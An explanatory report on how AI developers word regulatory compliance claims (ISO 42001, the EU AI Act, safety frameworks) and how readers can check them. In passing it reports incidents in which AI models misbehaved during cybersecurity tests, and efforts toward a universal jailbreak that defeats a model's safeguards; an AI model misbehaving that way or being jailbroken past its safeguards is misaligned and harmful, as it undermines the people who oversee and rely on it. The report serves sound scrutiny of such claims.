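# Regulatory compliance claims in AI model releases: what they say, who checks them, and how to judge them

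## What is a compliance claim, and what kinds of rule does it refer to?

When companies release an AI model, they often say in the accompanying documents that the model or the company complies with a law, a technical standard or a safety policy. These claims matter most to people who cannot test the model themselves, such as a bank choosing a supplier or a regulator deciding which companies to look at first.

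IBM's release of Granite 4.0, a family of small language models that anyone may download, is a typical case. *IBM Granite 4.0* (Soule and Bergmann, 2025), the company's October announcement, called them "the world's first open models to receive ISO 42001 certification". *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* (Crouse, 2025), published on the news site TechRepublic, repeated the claim and attributed it to IBM. A reader might conclude that an outsider tested the models and found them safe, or only that IBM runs its AI work in an orderly way. The right conclusion depends on what kind of rule ISO 42001 is, who did the checking and what they looked at.

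A compliance claim is a public statement that a developer or its model meets, follows or is certified under a named law, standard, code or safety framework. Because the claim names a rule, such as ISO 42001, a reader can look up the text, which isn't possible with general praise like "built responsibly". A statement can also name a rule without claiming to comply with it. EPFL's *Apertus* announcement says the Swiss open model was developed "with due consideration to" Swiss data protection and copyright law and the transparency obligations of the EU AI Act. A developer can give due consideration to a duty and still fail to meet it, though a hurried reader may take this wording as a claim to comply.

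Compliance claims are most visible in the release announcement, a blog post or press release aimed at customers and journalists. A model card is released with the model and describes its uses, limits and test results. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) traces the model card to a proposal by Mitchell and colleagues for a short document to accompany a trained model. The system card grew out of the model card and is a longer release document that reports safety tests, risk findings and safeguards. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 is 124 pages long. A safety framework underlies these documents. It is a policy in which the developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Many companies also keep a trust page, a web page for buyers that lists certificates and policies and is not tied to any one release.

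A single claim can be spread over several of these documents. According to Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, the model reached none of the Critical Capability Levels, the danger thresholds in the company's safety framework. Nobody can judge that claim from the card alone, because the definitions of the levels and the basis for the finding are in a separate report. Samadi worries that the card circulates widely while the more demanding evidence stays elsewhere.

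### Five kinds of rule

The rules that developers cite differ a good deal in who stands behind them and in what happens to a company that breaks them.

| Kind of rule | Example | Who wrote it | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding law | EU AI Act; California's SB 53 | Legislatures | The European Commission, for general-purpose models; California's attorney general | Fines or recall of the model in the EU; civil penalties in California |
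| Certifiable standard | ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations | A certification body that the developer hires | Suspension or loss of the certificate |
| Guidance that nobody certifies | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | NIST, a US government agency | Nobody, unless a buyer or regulator asks | Nothing under the guidance itself |
| Voluntary code or accord | EU Code of Practice; Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Experts convened by the Commission; governments and companies | The Commission, for the EU Code; mostly the signatories themselves, for accords | Loss of one way to show compliance with the AI Act; for accords, bad publicity |
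| The developer's own safety framework | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The developer | The developer and any outsider it invites | Whatever the developer decides, unless a law gives the framework force |

Both laws in the table are recent. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products, took effect in August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, according to Anthropic's summary. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out its plans for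 complying. A developer that writes "we comply" with either law is primarily giving its own reading of its legal position.

Guidance is the least binding kind of rule. Samadi assessed system cards against the NIST framework and other US federal papers, but made clear that these are not legal standards for private laboratories. A company can truthfully write that it "aligns with" the NIST framework after adopting as much of it as it chooses, because nobody has set how much is enough.

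The rows of the table overlap, because a law can give legal weight to an otherwise voluntary text. The EU Code of Practice is the clearest example. GPAI providers can sign the Code and use it to show that they meet the AI Act, or they can show this by other means. However, following the Code's copyright chapter does not guarantee compliance with copyright law, which the courts interpret.

Something similar has happened to safety frameworks. Anthropic now has two. It offers its Frontier Compliance Framework under SB 53 and other regulation, and it describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that may go beyond the law or differ from it. The company lists the voluntary policy alongside accords such as the G7's Hiroshima Process code of conduct and the commitments developers made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. A phrase like "in line with our safety framework" can therefore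 refer to a document backed by a legal duty or to one the company is free to rewrite, so readers have to check which document is meant.

### Who checked, and what they call it

Engineers and trade officials developed a vocabulary for checking things long before anyone applied it to AI. Its reference text, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles* (2020), sorts checks by the checker's relation to the thing checked.

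The provider carries out a first-party check on its own product or organisation. A check by a hired consultant is still first-party if the developer directs the work. A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest in the result, typically a customer. The standard also counts checks by regulators as second-party, on the ground that regulators represent users. A third-party check comes from a body that is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the result. People in AI use "third-party" for almost any outsider, which can hide how much the developer controls what the outsider sees.

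When a provider itself states that it meets a requirement, the proper term is "declaration". Many people call this "self-certification", but the entry for *first-party attestation* in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, advises against that term because it can be confused with the work of certification bodies.

A declaration can be a legitimate way to show compliance. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a NIST primer, explain that formal declarations come with supporting documents such as test reports. Industries generally rely on them where a failure would do little harm, or where there are suitable penalties for selling a faulty product or ways to get it off the market. Claims under a developer's own safety framework are nearly always declarations, but they fit these conditions badly. The harms they concern include biological weapons and large cyberattacks,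 so relying on declarations would require penalties or recalls, and a purely voluntary framework provides neither.

Five further words describe what a checker does, and developers do not always keep them apart.

In AI, an evaluation is normally a test in which somebody runs a model on a set of tasks and records how it does. The nearest ISO/IEC term is testing, which means determining a characteristic of something by a set procedure. Carnahan and Phelps stress that a test produces information and does not include any statement that the thing passed. People can evaluate documents in the same way. In August 2026 an outside group scored the summary of training data that the Apertus team had published for version 1.5 of its model. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) reports scores that inform readers but do not certify anything, including 87 for transparency and 84 for usefulness for the document as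 a whole, and only 48 for the clarity of its general information.

An audit compares evidence with requirements set in advance. The auditor has to conclude how far the organisation or product meets them, whereas an evaluation can end with only a score.

Attestation, the next step, means issuing a statement that someone has shown the requirements to be met. Buyers tend to miss the ISO/IEC text's caution that such a statement does not by itself give any contractual or legal guarantee. In AI governance, the term is broader and covers any signed statement, from an identified party or a secure chip, about which specific claim was checked and what the check found.

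Certification is attestation by a third party. A developer may test its own model and declare the result, but in StandardsPortal's chart of roles, neither the developer nor the organisation that wrote the standard takes part in certification. ISO, for example, issues no certificates and states that no company can be certified by ISO, so the common phrase "ISO-certified" at best means "certified by another organisation against an ISO standard".

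Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifying body is competent and impartial. It is not compulsory, and ISO notes that a certifier without it is not necessarily a bad one.

IBM's certificate shows how certification and accreditation fit together. Gauthier and Leist report in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that the audit firm Schellman examined IBM and issued the certificate, and that the American accreditation body ANAB had recognised Schellman for this work in 2024. Soule and Bergmann write that Granite received "accreditation" under the standard, but IBM received certification from Schellman, which is the accredited party.

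A third-party certifier can still have a stake in its client's goodwill. Under ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025), known as ISO/IEC 42006, a certifier may not advise its ISO 42001 clients on managing AI or carry out their internal audits, but it may take their fees. Gauthier and Leist write warmly of IBM's "trusted, long-term relationship" with Schellman. Such a relationship is compatible with independence as the standards define it, because they require only freedom from another party's control.

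### Company, model and product

The last question about any claim is what it covers. Three things are easy to confuse: the company's management processes (its policies, responsibilities and records), the model (one particular trained system), and the product (the service people use, with filters, instructions and monitoring built around a model).

A reassuring finding about a product may not apply to the model inside it, or to another version of that model. In its safety report on the model Muse Spark, which Samadi examined, Meta found that the model's abilities in chemistry and biology had probably reached its high-risk category before safeguards were applied. Meta judged the remaining risk acceptable after placing several layers of safeguards around the model in its Meta AI service, so that judgment doesn't cover the same model run without them. OpenAI warned in the system card for its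 o1 model that it had tested a near-final version, and that the one customers used might perform differently.

The Granite claim involves the other gap, between company and model. According to Gauthier and Leist, Schellman certified the AI management system of IBM Granite. ISO/IEC 42006 defines such a system as a set of elements of an organisation that establish policies, objectives and the processes for achieving them. On its *Granite trust, safety and security* page, IBM correctly states that the management system for the Granite language models is certified. The page already has instructions for Granite 5.0, and it cites one certification for the whole line of language models. A test result for a particular model could not carry over from one generation to the next in this way.

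The release announcement mostly leaves out the management system and says that the models themselves "receive" the certification. In another article on IBM's site, a company representative speaks of "an ISO-certified open-source model". Soule and Bergmann then tell organisations that they can build with Granite 4.0 confidently, even in highly regulated industries. Each claim goes only slightly further than the last, and the true statement at the start makes the later ones sound established. A reader may end up believing that auditors measured how often Granite gives dangerous or false answers, but the certificate does not support that.

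Certification rules address this mistake, and NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which India's accreditation body uses to assess certifiers, reproduces the relevant clauses. An ISO 42001 certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, and the certifier must contractually bar its clients from implying that it has certified a product. If a client does so anyway, the certifier must act, with options ranging from requesting a correction to withdrawing the certificate and taking legal action. Schellman's *ISO 27001 CERTIFICATION MARKETING GUIDELINES*, written for an information security standard, contain the same ban. A company that wants a mark on the AI product itself can seek one through a separate product certification scheme.

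Whether IBM's wording crosses that line is for Schellman to decide. In IBM's defence, the audit covered the practices that produce Granite, including data handling and technical safeguards, and careful practices probably produce better models. But the inference from practices to models is loose. Carnahan and Phelps note that a standard covering only a coffee pot's cord cannot establish that the pot is electrically safe, however well the cord performs. Likewise, an audit can establish that IBM has a procedure for testing its models against attack without showing how well any model held up.

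Safety-washing means making people believe that a product is safe, or that a company prioritizes safety, when that isn't true. IBM's phrasing does not prove safety-washing, because a loosely worded claim about a safe model would mislead readers about the evidence but not about the model's safety.

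## What do developers say about compliance when they release a model, and to whom?

IBM could cite a certificate when it released Granite 4.0. Developers that cite a law or their own safety framework usually have no certificate, so readers have to rely on how the developer words its claim.

The statements below come from pages that IBM, OpenAI, Anthropic and the developers of Apertus published in 2025 and 2026. They were hand-picked to cover closed models, models that anyone can download, and a European model whose developers promote it partly on legal grounds. They show how developers word compliance claims, but not how common such claims are, because the sample includes only releases that make them.

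OpenAI's *EU AI Act* is a help page for customers on how the company approaches the law. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) covers one model that the company offers in two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anyone can use Fable, which has safeguards that block risky work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only vetted organisations can get it directly.

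### What the wording commits a developer to

The table starts with the wording that commits a developer to most.

| Wording | Example | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| "Certified" | IBM: Granite's management system "is ISO 42001 certified" | There is no valid certificate, or it does not cover the thing named |
| "Compliant with" | EPFL, in the title of the Apertus paper: "Open and Compliant LLMs" | The developer has breached any duty that applies |
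| "In accordance with" | OpenAI: it publishes training-data summaries "in accordance with our obligations under Article 53(1)(d)" | The summaries are missing, or lack something the provision requires |
| "Aligned with" | Soule and Bergmann: Granite is "aligned with internationally recognized best practices" | The developer's practices plainly contradict the text |
| "Designed to support" or "built to meet" | EPFL and its partners, on the Apertus home page: "Built to meet EU AI Act requirements" | The developer never had that aim |
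| "Committed to" | OpenAI: "committed to developing models that comply with applicable EU AI Act requirements" | The developer does not mean it |
| "Tested with" | Soule and Bergmann: EY and Lockheed Martin had "early access to test Granite 4.0's capabilities" | The test never took place |

"Certified" comes first because it commits the developer to a fact that someone else controls. A buyer can ask for the certificate and read what it covers. "Compliant with" is a broader claim, since one breach makes it false, but it is much harder to check. With a law as new as the AI Act, nobody may know a breach has happened until a regulator or court decides, so a developer can make the claim in good faith and be wrong. Developers can also claim compliance without saying what they comply with. The title of the Apertus paper names no law, and in the abstract EPFL and its partners refer to "data compliance",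 which concerns how they gathered the training data.

"In accordance with" can be more informative than either. OpenAI uses it for a single act, publishing summaries of the content that went into its models, and cites the exact provision, so a reader can compare a summary with the legal text. Such wording is less informative when the developer wrote the text it cites. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company tested the model's level of risk "as outlined in our RSP [Responsible Scaling Policy] and Frontier Compliance Framework". To disprove this, someone would have to find a step that the two documents require and that Anthropic skipped, but Anthropic wrote both documents and decides in the first instance what they require.

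"Aligned with" can mean that a developer follows every measure in a text or only that it is heading in the same direction. OpenAI writes that its Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices "align with emerging legal requirements", including the EU Code of Practice, but doesn't say which it means. IBM's certificate is definite, but Soule and Bergmann describe it as "certifying that Granite is aligned with" best practices, which is ambiguous in the same way.

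A claim about a model's design describes what the developer intended, so "Built to meet EU AI Act requirements" could remain true even if a regulator found that Apertus failed to meet them. Likewise, a supplier that calls its health tool "designed to support HIPAA compliance", after the US law on the privacy of health information, leaves the hospital responsible for complying. The hospital still needs suitable contracts, access controls and staff training. However, the details that follow a vague headline sometimes commit the developer to more than the headline. On the Apertus home page, EPFL and its partners also say that the model "respects opt-outs, removes PII, prevents memorization". PII is personally identifiable information, and memorisation is when a model can repeat its training text word for word. A researcher who got Apertus to reproduce a long passage from its training data would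 have good evidence against the memorisation claim.

"Tested with" comes last because such a claim can be true without having anything to do with compliance, even though it is easy to disprove. EY and Lockheed Martin tried Granite on business tasks, but Soule and Bergmann give no results from either company. Anthropic is more specific in its card for Mythos 5.1, where it reports that outside testing by the research group METR was consistent with one of its risk assessments, and that Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself.

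Claims can also become stronger as other people repeat them. In the Apertus press release, which the telecoms company Swisscom also published on 2 September 2025, the developers promised only "due consideration" to the laws they named. *Swiss universities unveil fully open source AI model*, a news item on DeepLearning.AI's community site, describes the model's open documentation as "ensuring compliance with Swiss data protection laws and EU AI Act transparency requirements". Thorough documentation helps a lot in meeting a transparency duty. It helps much less with data protection law, which also covers whether the developers should have used someone's personal data at all. A buyer who learned of Apertus from the news item would think the developers had promised more than they did.

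### Who the claims are for

Corporate buyers are the most obvious audience. A bank or insurer that adopts a model may have to show its auditors, its board or a regulator that it chose carefully, and its purchasing team can put a named standard on file. In an article on the Granite 4.0 launch, IBM describes the models as a choice for developers who want something lightweight and for "executives who require assurances of trust and governance". It adds that enterprises have long been wary of open-source software because of security gaps and doubts about who is accountable. Using a certificate to reassure these buyers is legitimate, because a company that downloads a free model may have no supplier to question, and evidence that an auditor has looked at the developer's practices partly makes up for that.

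IBM also offers these buyers an uncapped indemnity against intellectual property claims over content that Granite generates, according to Soule and Bergmann. IBM would have to pay if its confidence in the training data proved misplaced, so the indemnity is worth more to a buyer than most of the descriptive language around it. But it applies only to use on watsonx.ai, IBM's own platform, so a company that runs the free download on its own machines isn't covered. Nor does it cover other kinds of complaints, such as that the model gave dangerous advice.

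Public bodies have similar needs, and often have to defend their choice of supplier under procurement rules. Gauthier and Leist expect certification to give confidence in settings that include the public sector, financial services and healthcare. A named certificate is far easier to specify in a tender than "responsible AI". *Apertus 1.5*, EPFL's announcement of the model's newer version, also addresses public institutions, and invites them to inspect the model's training data, code and development process. An agency with technical staff can therefore check some of the Apertus claims itself, which it could not do with a closed model.

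OpenAI's help page is mainly useful to downstream developers, the companies that build their own products on its models. These companies can have their own duties under the AI Act, and may need information that only the model's developer has. OpenAI gives its EU customers a form for requesting model documentation. It also adds signals such as watermarks to identify images and audio as AI-generated, and tells customers they can carry these forward without further investment. But it says customers are "responsible for assessing and complying with the legal obligations that apply to them", so it does not promise that a customer's product complies just because OpenAI does.

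Some sentences in release documents make little sense as marketing and seem to be written for regulators. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic names Anthropic Ireland, Limited as the provider of its general-purpose models in the European Economic Area, so EU officials know which company to contact. The card also refers to Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers both the EU Code and SB 53 and gives officials a written account to compare later with what the company did. OpenAI's page serves a related purpose by giving people a way to complain about its compliance with the Code's copyright chapter.

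Governments can also affect whether a model is available. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its November 2026 model, links to an earlier notice that the company had restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations after the US government approved it. A developer in that position has good reason to explain its safeguards to officials as well as customers.

None of the statements in the sample is addressed to investors, but investors have an interest in them because a fine or recall under the AI Act could cost a developer a good deal of revenue. A compliance claim signals to investors that management thinks it has this risk under control. They would learn more from a precise claim than from a confident one, because a precise claim shows which duties the company has worked through.

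### What the announcement leaves to the longer document

An omission from a release announcement matters when the missing information would change what a reader concludes. Otherwise it isn't suspicious, because announcements are shorter than model cards.

IBM's announcement of the Granite certificate mostly leaves out the management system, and it also gives a different impression of the audit from IBM's longer article on the certificate. In the announcement, Soule and Bergmann present an "extensive, months-long external audit" as a sign of rigour. In the article, Gauthier and Leist report that IBM completed the process in under three months with zero non-conformities, meaning that the auditor recorded no failure to meet the standard. Both accounts can be true. Gauthier and Leist present the speed as a sign that IBM's practices were already mature, but a sceptic could take it as a sign of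 a light audit, and the duration alone can't settle which reading is right.

In June 2026, Anthropic's announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* introduced Fable as "a Mythos-class model that we've made safe for general use". This safety claim names no rule, so on its own it gives readers no standard to judge it by. It also applies only to Fable, whose safety depends on classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests and pass them to an older model. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some of those protections lifted.

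The company was fairly open in the announcement about the limits of these safeguards. It wrote that more than 1,000 hours of testing in an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak, a method that defeats all of a model's safeguards. It also said that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had made progress towards one in brief testing, and that it is probably impossible to prevent such methods completely. It said it had begun to block most biology requests because it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set was enough.

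The announcement does not mention CB-2, the higher of Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic concluded in the system card that the model had not crossed this threshold, but said the judgment was much less clear than for previous models. A customer who read only the announcement would know that Anthropic was being careful about biology, but not that it had found this decision hard.

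The summary and body of a model card can differ. The June card's summary originally rated the risk from misalignment, meaning the model acting against its developers' intentions, as "low", while the body rated it "very low". Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary on 25 June. The error had made the model sound riskier than the company believed, so summaries don't always favor the developer. By September, the company had raised its rating to "low" in the Mythos 5.1 card, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. A buyer who had kept the June wording on file would have had an outdated assurance within three months.

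In the September card, Anthropic expresses different degrees of confidence in the summary and the findings. The summary is more cautious about CB-2. There, Anthropic holds its judgment "with some uncertainty", but in the findings it says it has "determined" that the model does not cross the threshold. The findings are more cautious about CB-1, the lower threshold, which concerns known weapons. In the summary, Anthropic judges that the model has the relevant capabilities, but in the findings it writes that this is difficult to say with full confidence and that it treats such models as having them as a precaution. Samadi warns that readers may remember a risk label and forget how the developer arrived at it. Readers of this card might also come away with the wrong degree of confidence, depending on which page they read.

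The tests in the September card help explain why Anthropic was unsure about CB-2. In one exercise, pairs made up of a biologist and an expert in using language models had 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, which suggests that the model made up for much of the expertise the microbiologists lacked. But no expert who tried to plan an attack with the model rated its help as equal to that of a world-leading specialist. Two chemistry experts compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a score of zero. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence, pointed out how much the judgment depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work.

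Anthropic reached the same conclusion about CB-2 in November, for Mythos 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Fable has "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards". On the Mythos product page, Anthropic says it tests its models to ensure they "meet Anthropic's standards for safety, security, and reliability", and refers readers to the card for the results. Anthropic sets these standards itself, so the strength of the claim depends on how strict they are.

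The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). In the main biology exercise, no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees that the model had not crossed CB-2, but asks what higher number would have led Anthropic to decide otherwise. This is a serious gap in the claim, because unless the developer says which result would cross the threshold, an outsider can disagree with its judgment but will struggle to show that it is false.

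Anthropic has been more definite about another threshold, for models that can automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. It found that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed this threshold, partly because it had seen no sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress due to AI, which was one of two reasons it gave. Mowshowitz rejected the equivalent finding for Mythos 5.2, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He could make that argument because Anthropic had published a figure to compare with the estimate.

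## What checks support a claim of compliance with the EU AI Act?

Mowshowitz could dispute Anthropic's finding because the company had published a figure. Claims of compliance with the EU AI Act usually give outsiders less evidence to examine, because developers send most of it to the regulator or keep it on file until the regulator asks. No public body approves a general-purpose model before its release. The European Commission can check a claim afterwards, and it gained strong powers to do so in August 2026. As of early December, however, its best-known inquiries, into OpenAI and Anthropic, had not gone beyond questions and answers.

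### What the Act requires, and who sees the results

The duties fall on a GPAI model's provider, normally the company that develops the model and first offers it on the EU market under its own name. Under the European Commission's rough test, a model normally counts as GPAI if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, meaning it could do serious harm across the EU, for example to public health or security. A provider can contest this by showing that the model is less capable than would be expected from that much computation, but generally not by pointing to its safeguards.

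The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises these models. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes it as the only body with authority to enforce the GPAI rules.

| Duty | Which providers | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation of the model and its development | All, except those of open-source models without systemic risk | The AI Office, on request |
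| Information for companies that build on the model | The same | Those companies |
| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | All | The AI Office; the Code encourages a public summary |
| A summary of the training content | All | Everyone |
| Testing the model, and assessing and reducing systemic risks | Those of models with systemic risk | The AI Office; sometimes the public, in summary |
| Reporting serious incidents | Those of models with systemic risk | Regulators |
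| Protecting the model and its hardware from attack | Those of models with systemic risk | The AI Office, if it asks |

The training summary is the only item in the table that every provider must publish. The Commission supplied a template for it in 2025, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. OpenAI says it publishes these summaries in accordance with Article 53(1)(d), and this is one of the few claims about the Act that anyone can check. Many developers would fail such a check, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in August 2026 that many had published only sketchy information about their training data, or none. If a developer claims to comply with the Act but has no summary for a model the rules already cover, the claim is false.

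It can be hard to tell whether the rules already cover a model, though. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The Commission treats every version that a provider derives from the same large pre-training run, the first stage of training, as the same model. A developer could therefore release a "new" model in late 2026 that still benefits from the delay, and a claim that this model is compliant may be true only because the rules don't apply to it yet. The Commission acknowledges that determining whether a release is legally new may require unpublished details about its training.

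A company that builds its own product on someone else's model does not normally have the GPAI duties. It becomes the model's provider only if it changes the model substantially. As a rough guide, the Commission treats a change as substantial if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

### Why nobody issues a certificate

The Act's formal approval procedure applies to high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who can get a loan. Before selling such a system, the provider must show that it meets the legal requirements through a conformity assessment. The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, attaches the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database. In many cases the provider may carry out the assessment itself, so a CE marking does not always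 mean that an outsider has checked the system.

GPAI models have no equivalent procedure, probably largely because the high-risk rules concern particular uses and a general-purpose model has no single use to assess. Lawmakers instead required providers to keep evidence and gave the AI Office power to demand it. A developer that describes its language model as "EU AI Act certified" is claiming a status that the Act does not offer. It may have a certificate from a private company, but this would only record that company's opinion.

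The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027. For systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. A supplier that advertises in 2026 that its recruitment tool meets the high-risk rules is therefore describing how it has prepared for rules that do not yet apply.

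Late technical standards were a main reason for the delay. Once the EU has published a reference to a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means regulators assume the company meets the legal duties the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. An international standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 does not have this effect unless the EU lists it. For GPAI models, the Act lets providers rely on the Code of Practice until a harmonised standard is available. Providers still seemed to be relying on the Code in December 2026, when Mätzler wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expected them to have signed it or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers, so he has seen these dealings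 at first hand. A developer that claims a presumption of conformity should be able to name the standard and its Official Journal reference.

### What signing the Code of Practice proves

A signature on the Code proves that the developer has made certain promises, but not that it has kept them. Signing also creates no presumption of conformity. A developer that hasn't signed isn't necessarily in breach, since providers may show compliance by other means.

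According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories whose models pose systemic risk must give the AI Office their complete, unredacted safety framework within five business days of confirming it. They must also send a report on each model before its release. They have to publish summaries of these documents only where this is needed to reduce risk. The Act does not require a system card, so a public card may leave out information that is in the confidential report.

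Some of the Code's requirements address weaknesses in existing release documents. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had not said what result would show that a model had crossed its CB-2 threshold. Under the Code, signatories must define and justify measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their models have not yet reached. They must also leave a safety margin in case their tests missed some of what a model can do. At least once a year, they must review whether they followed their own framework and explain any failures. The AI Office can therefore ask Anthropic Mowshowitz's question and insist on an answer, though the public might never see it.

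The Office also promised to work more closely with signatories. EUbusiness reported that in the first year the Office would help providers comply, particularly those that had signed. This probably improved compliance, but it also means that a year without public criticism of a signatory is weak evidence of how well that company was complying.

### Can a benchmark measure compliance?

In October 2024, before the Code existed, INSAIT's *First EU AI Act Compliance Evaluation Framework for Generative AI* (2024) announced COMPL-AI, an attempt to measure compliance by testing models directly. INSAIT, a Bulgarian institute, built it with ETH Zurich and the company LatticeFlow AI. The team translated the Act's broad principles into technical requirements, then assembled 27 benchmarks, standard sets of test questions or tasks that produce a score, to measure how well a model met those requirements.

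The team ran the tests on models from OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and others. Many scored only around 50% on cybersecurity and fairness, but most did well at avoiding harmful and toxic content, which the team attributed to companies' earlier work in that area. The team also reported that copyright and user privacy were still difficult to benchmark. This is a large gap for GPAI providers, because all of them must have a copyright policy.

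INSAIT announced that several leading models "fall short of meeting regulatory requirements". This claim was too strong, because the Act's duties for general-purpose AI models did not apply until August 2025 and set no pass mark for fairness or any other benchmark. The duties mostly concern documents and procedures, so a model could score 95% even if its provider had no copyright policy and had published no training summary. A low score would not prove a breach either, though for a model with systemic risk it might raise doubts about the provider's risk assessment. The scores also depended on the team's interpretation of the law. A Commission spokesperson welcomed the project as "a first step" in translating the Act into technical requirements, but did not adopt it as an official test.

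COMPL-AI was still useful because it showed which parts of a broad law can be turned into measurements. The framework is free and open source, so developers can run it on their own models, and its team invited others to add benchmarks. A developer that cites a score should say which version it used and which tests it ran. The 2024 results describe models that are now long out of date.

### Open-source models and open-washing

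Providers of open-source models have fewer duties, so developers have a legal reason as well as a commercial one to call a model open. If the model poses no systemic risk, its provider does not have to prepare technical documentation or information for companies that build on the model. The provider must still have a copyright policy and a training summary.

*Free, Open, and Untouchable?* (Cerqueira Da Costa, 2026) explains that to qualify for the exemption, a provider must release the model under a free and open licence and publish its weights (the numbers it learned in training), its architecture and information on how to use it. The provider decides for itself whether it qualifies, without advance approval, and also calculates the training computation that determines whether the law presumes systemic risk. An error in either judgment could wrongly release the provider from duties. The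 paper argues that the system depends mainly on providers' good faith and concern for their reputation.

His main worry is open-washing, which means presenting a model as more open than it is. Developers commonly do this by calling a model "open source" when people can download the weights but the training data is secret, and he names Meta's promotion of Llama as the best-known case. He also writes that 97% of Chinese open-source models have permissive licences but only 12% disclose basic training data. He gives no source for these figures, and they would not support his conclusion even if correct, because the exemption depends on publishing weights, architecture and usage information, so a provider can qualify while keeping its training data secret. If the 12% figure is right, though, many of these providers may be failing to publish the summary of training content that the Act requires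 even for open models.

Outsiders can test claims of openness more easily than most claims in this area, because the evidence is supposed to be public. The European Open Source AI Index, which covered the subject in *Open-washing and the EU AI act* (Liesenfeld, 2024), assesses the parts of a release separately. Its reviewers check what a developer has released, such as weights, data, code and documentation, and under what licence. They concluded that the Teuken models from OpenGPT-X, a German project, were less open than the project claimed. They found that Mistral 3 filled a gap for high-performance European models but set no new standard for openness. They called Lumo, an assistant from the privacy company Proton, "the least open 'open' AI assistant", the harshest of the three judgments.

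These verdicts do not determine whether a model qualifies for the exemption, because the Index also counts training data and code. A model with downloadable weights and a suitable licence could meet the Act's conditions and still score badly. A buyer who reads "open source" in a release announcement has to find out whether the developer means the legal category or the fuller openness that the Index measures.

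### What the AI Office can now do

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had four main powers, each in its own article of the Act. Cerqueira Da Costa wrote in April, before it had them, and could fairly say then that regulators had no way to verify what providers told them.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can start by requesting a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

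Article 92 allows the European Commission to examine the model, under a procedure set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Officials can ask for access to the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that runs the model, up to the level of access the provider's own employees have. They can also require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what they are testing. If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with that provider or any other over at least the previous 12 months. This requirement does not cover auditors hired by developers, such as Schellman, which IBM hired.

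If the Commission finds a problem, Article 93 allows it to order a provider to meet its duties or reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or have the model withdrawn or recalled (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission normally holds a structured dialogue first, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market based on an initial finding, before it opens formal proceedings.

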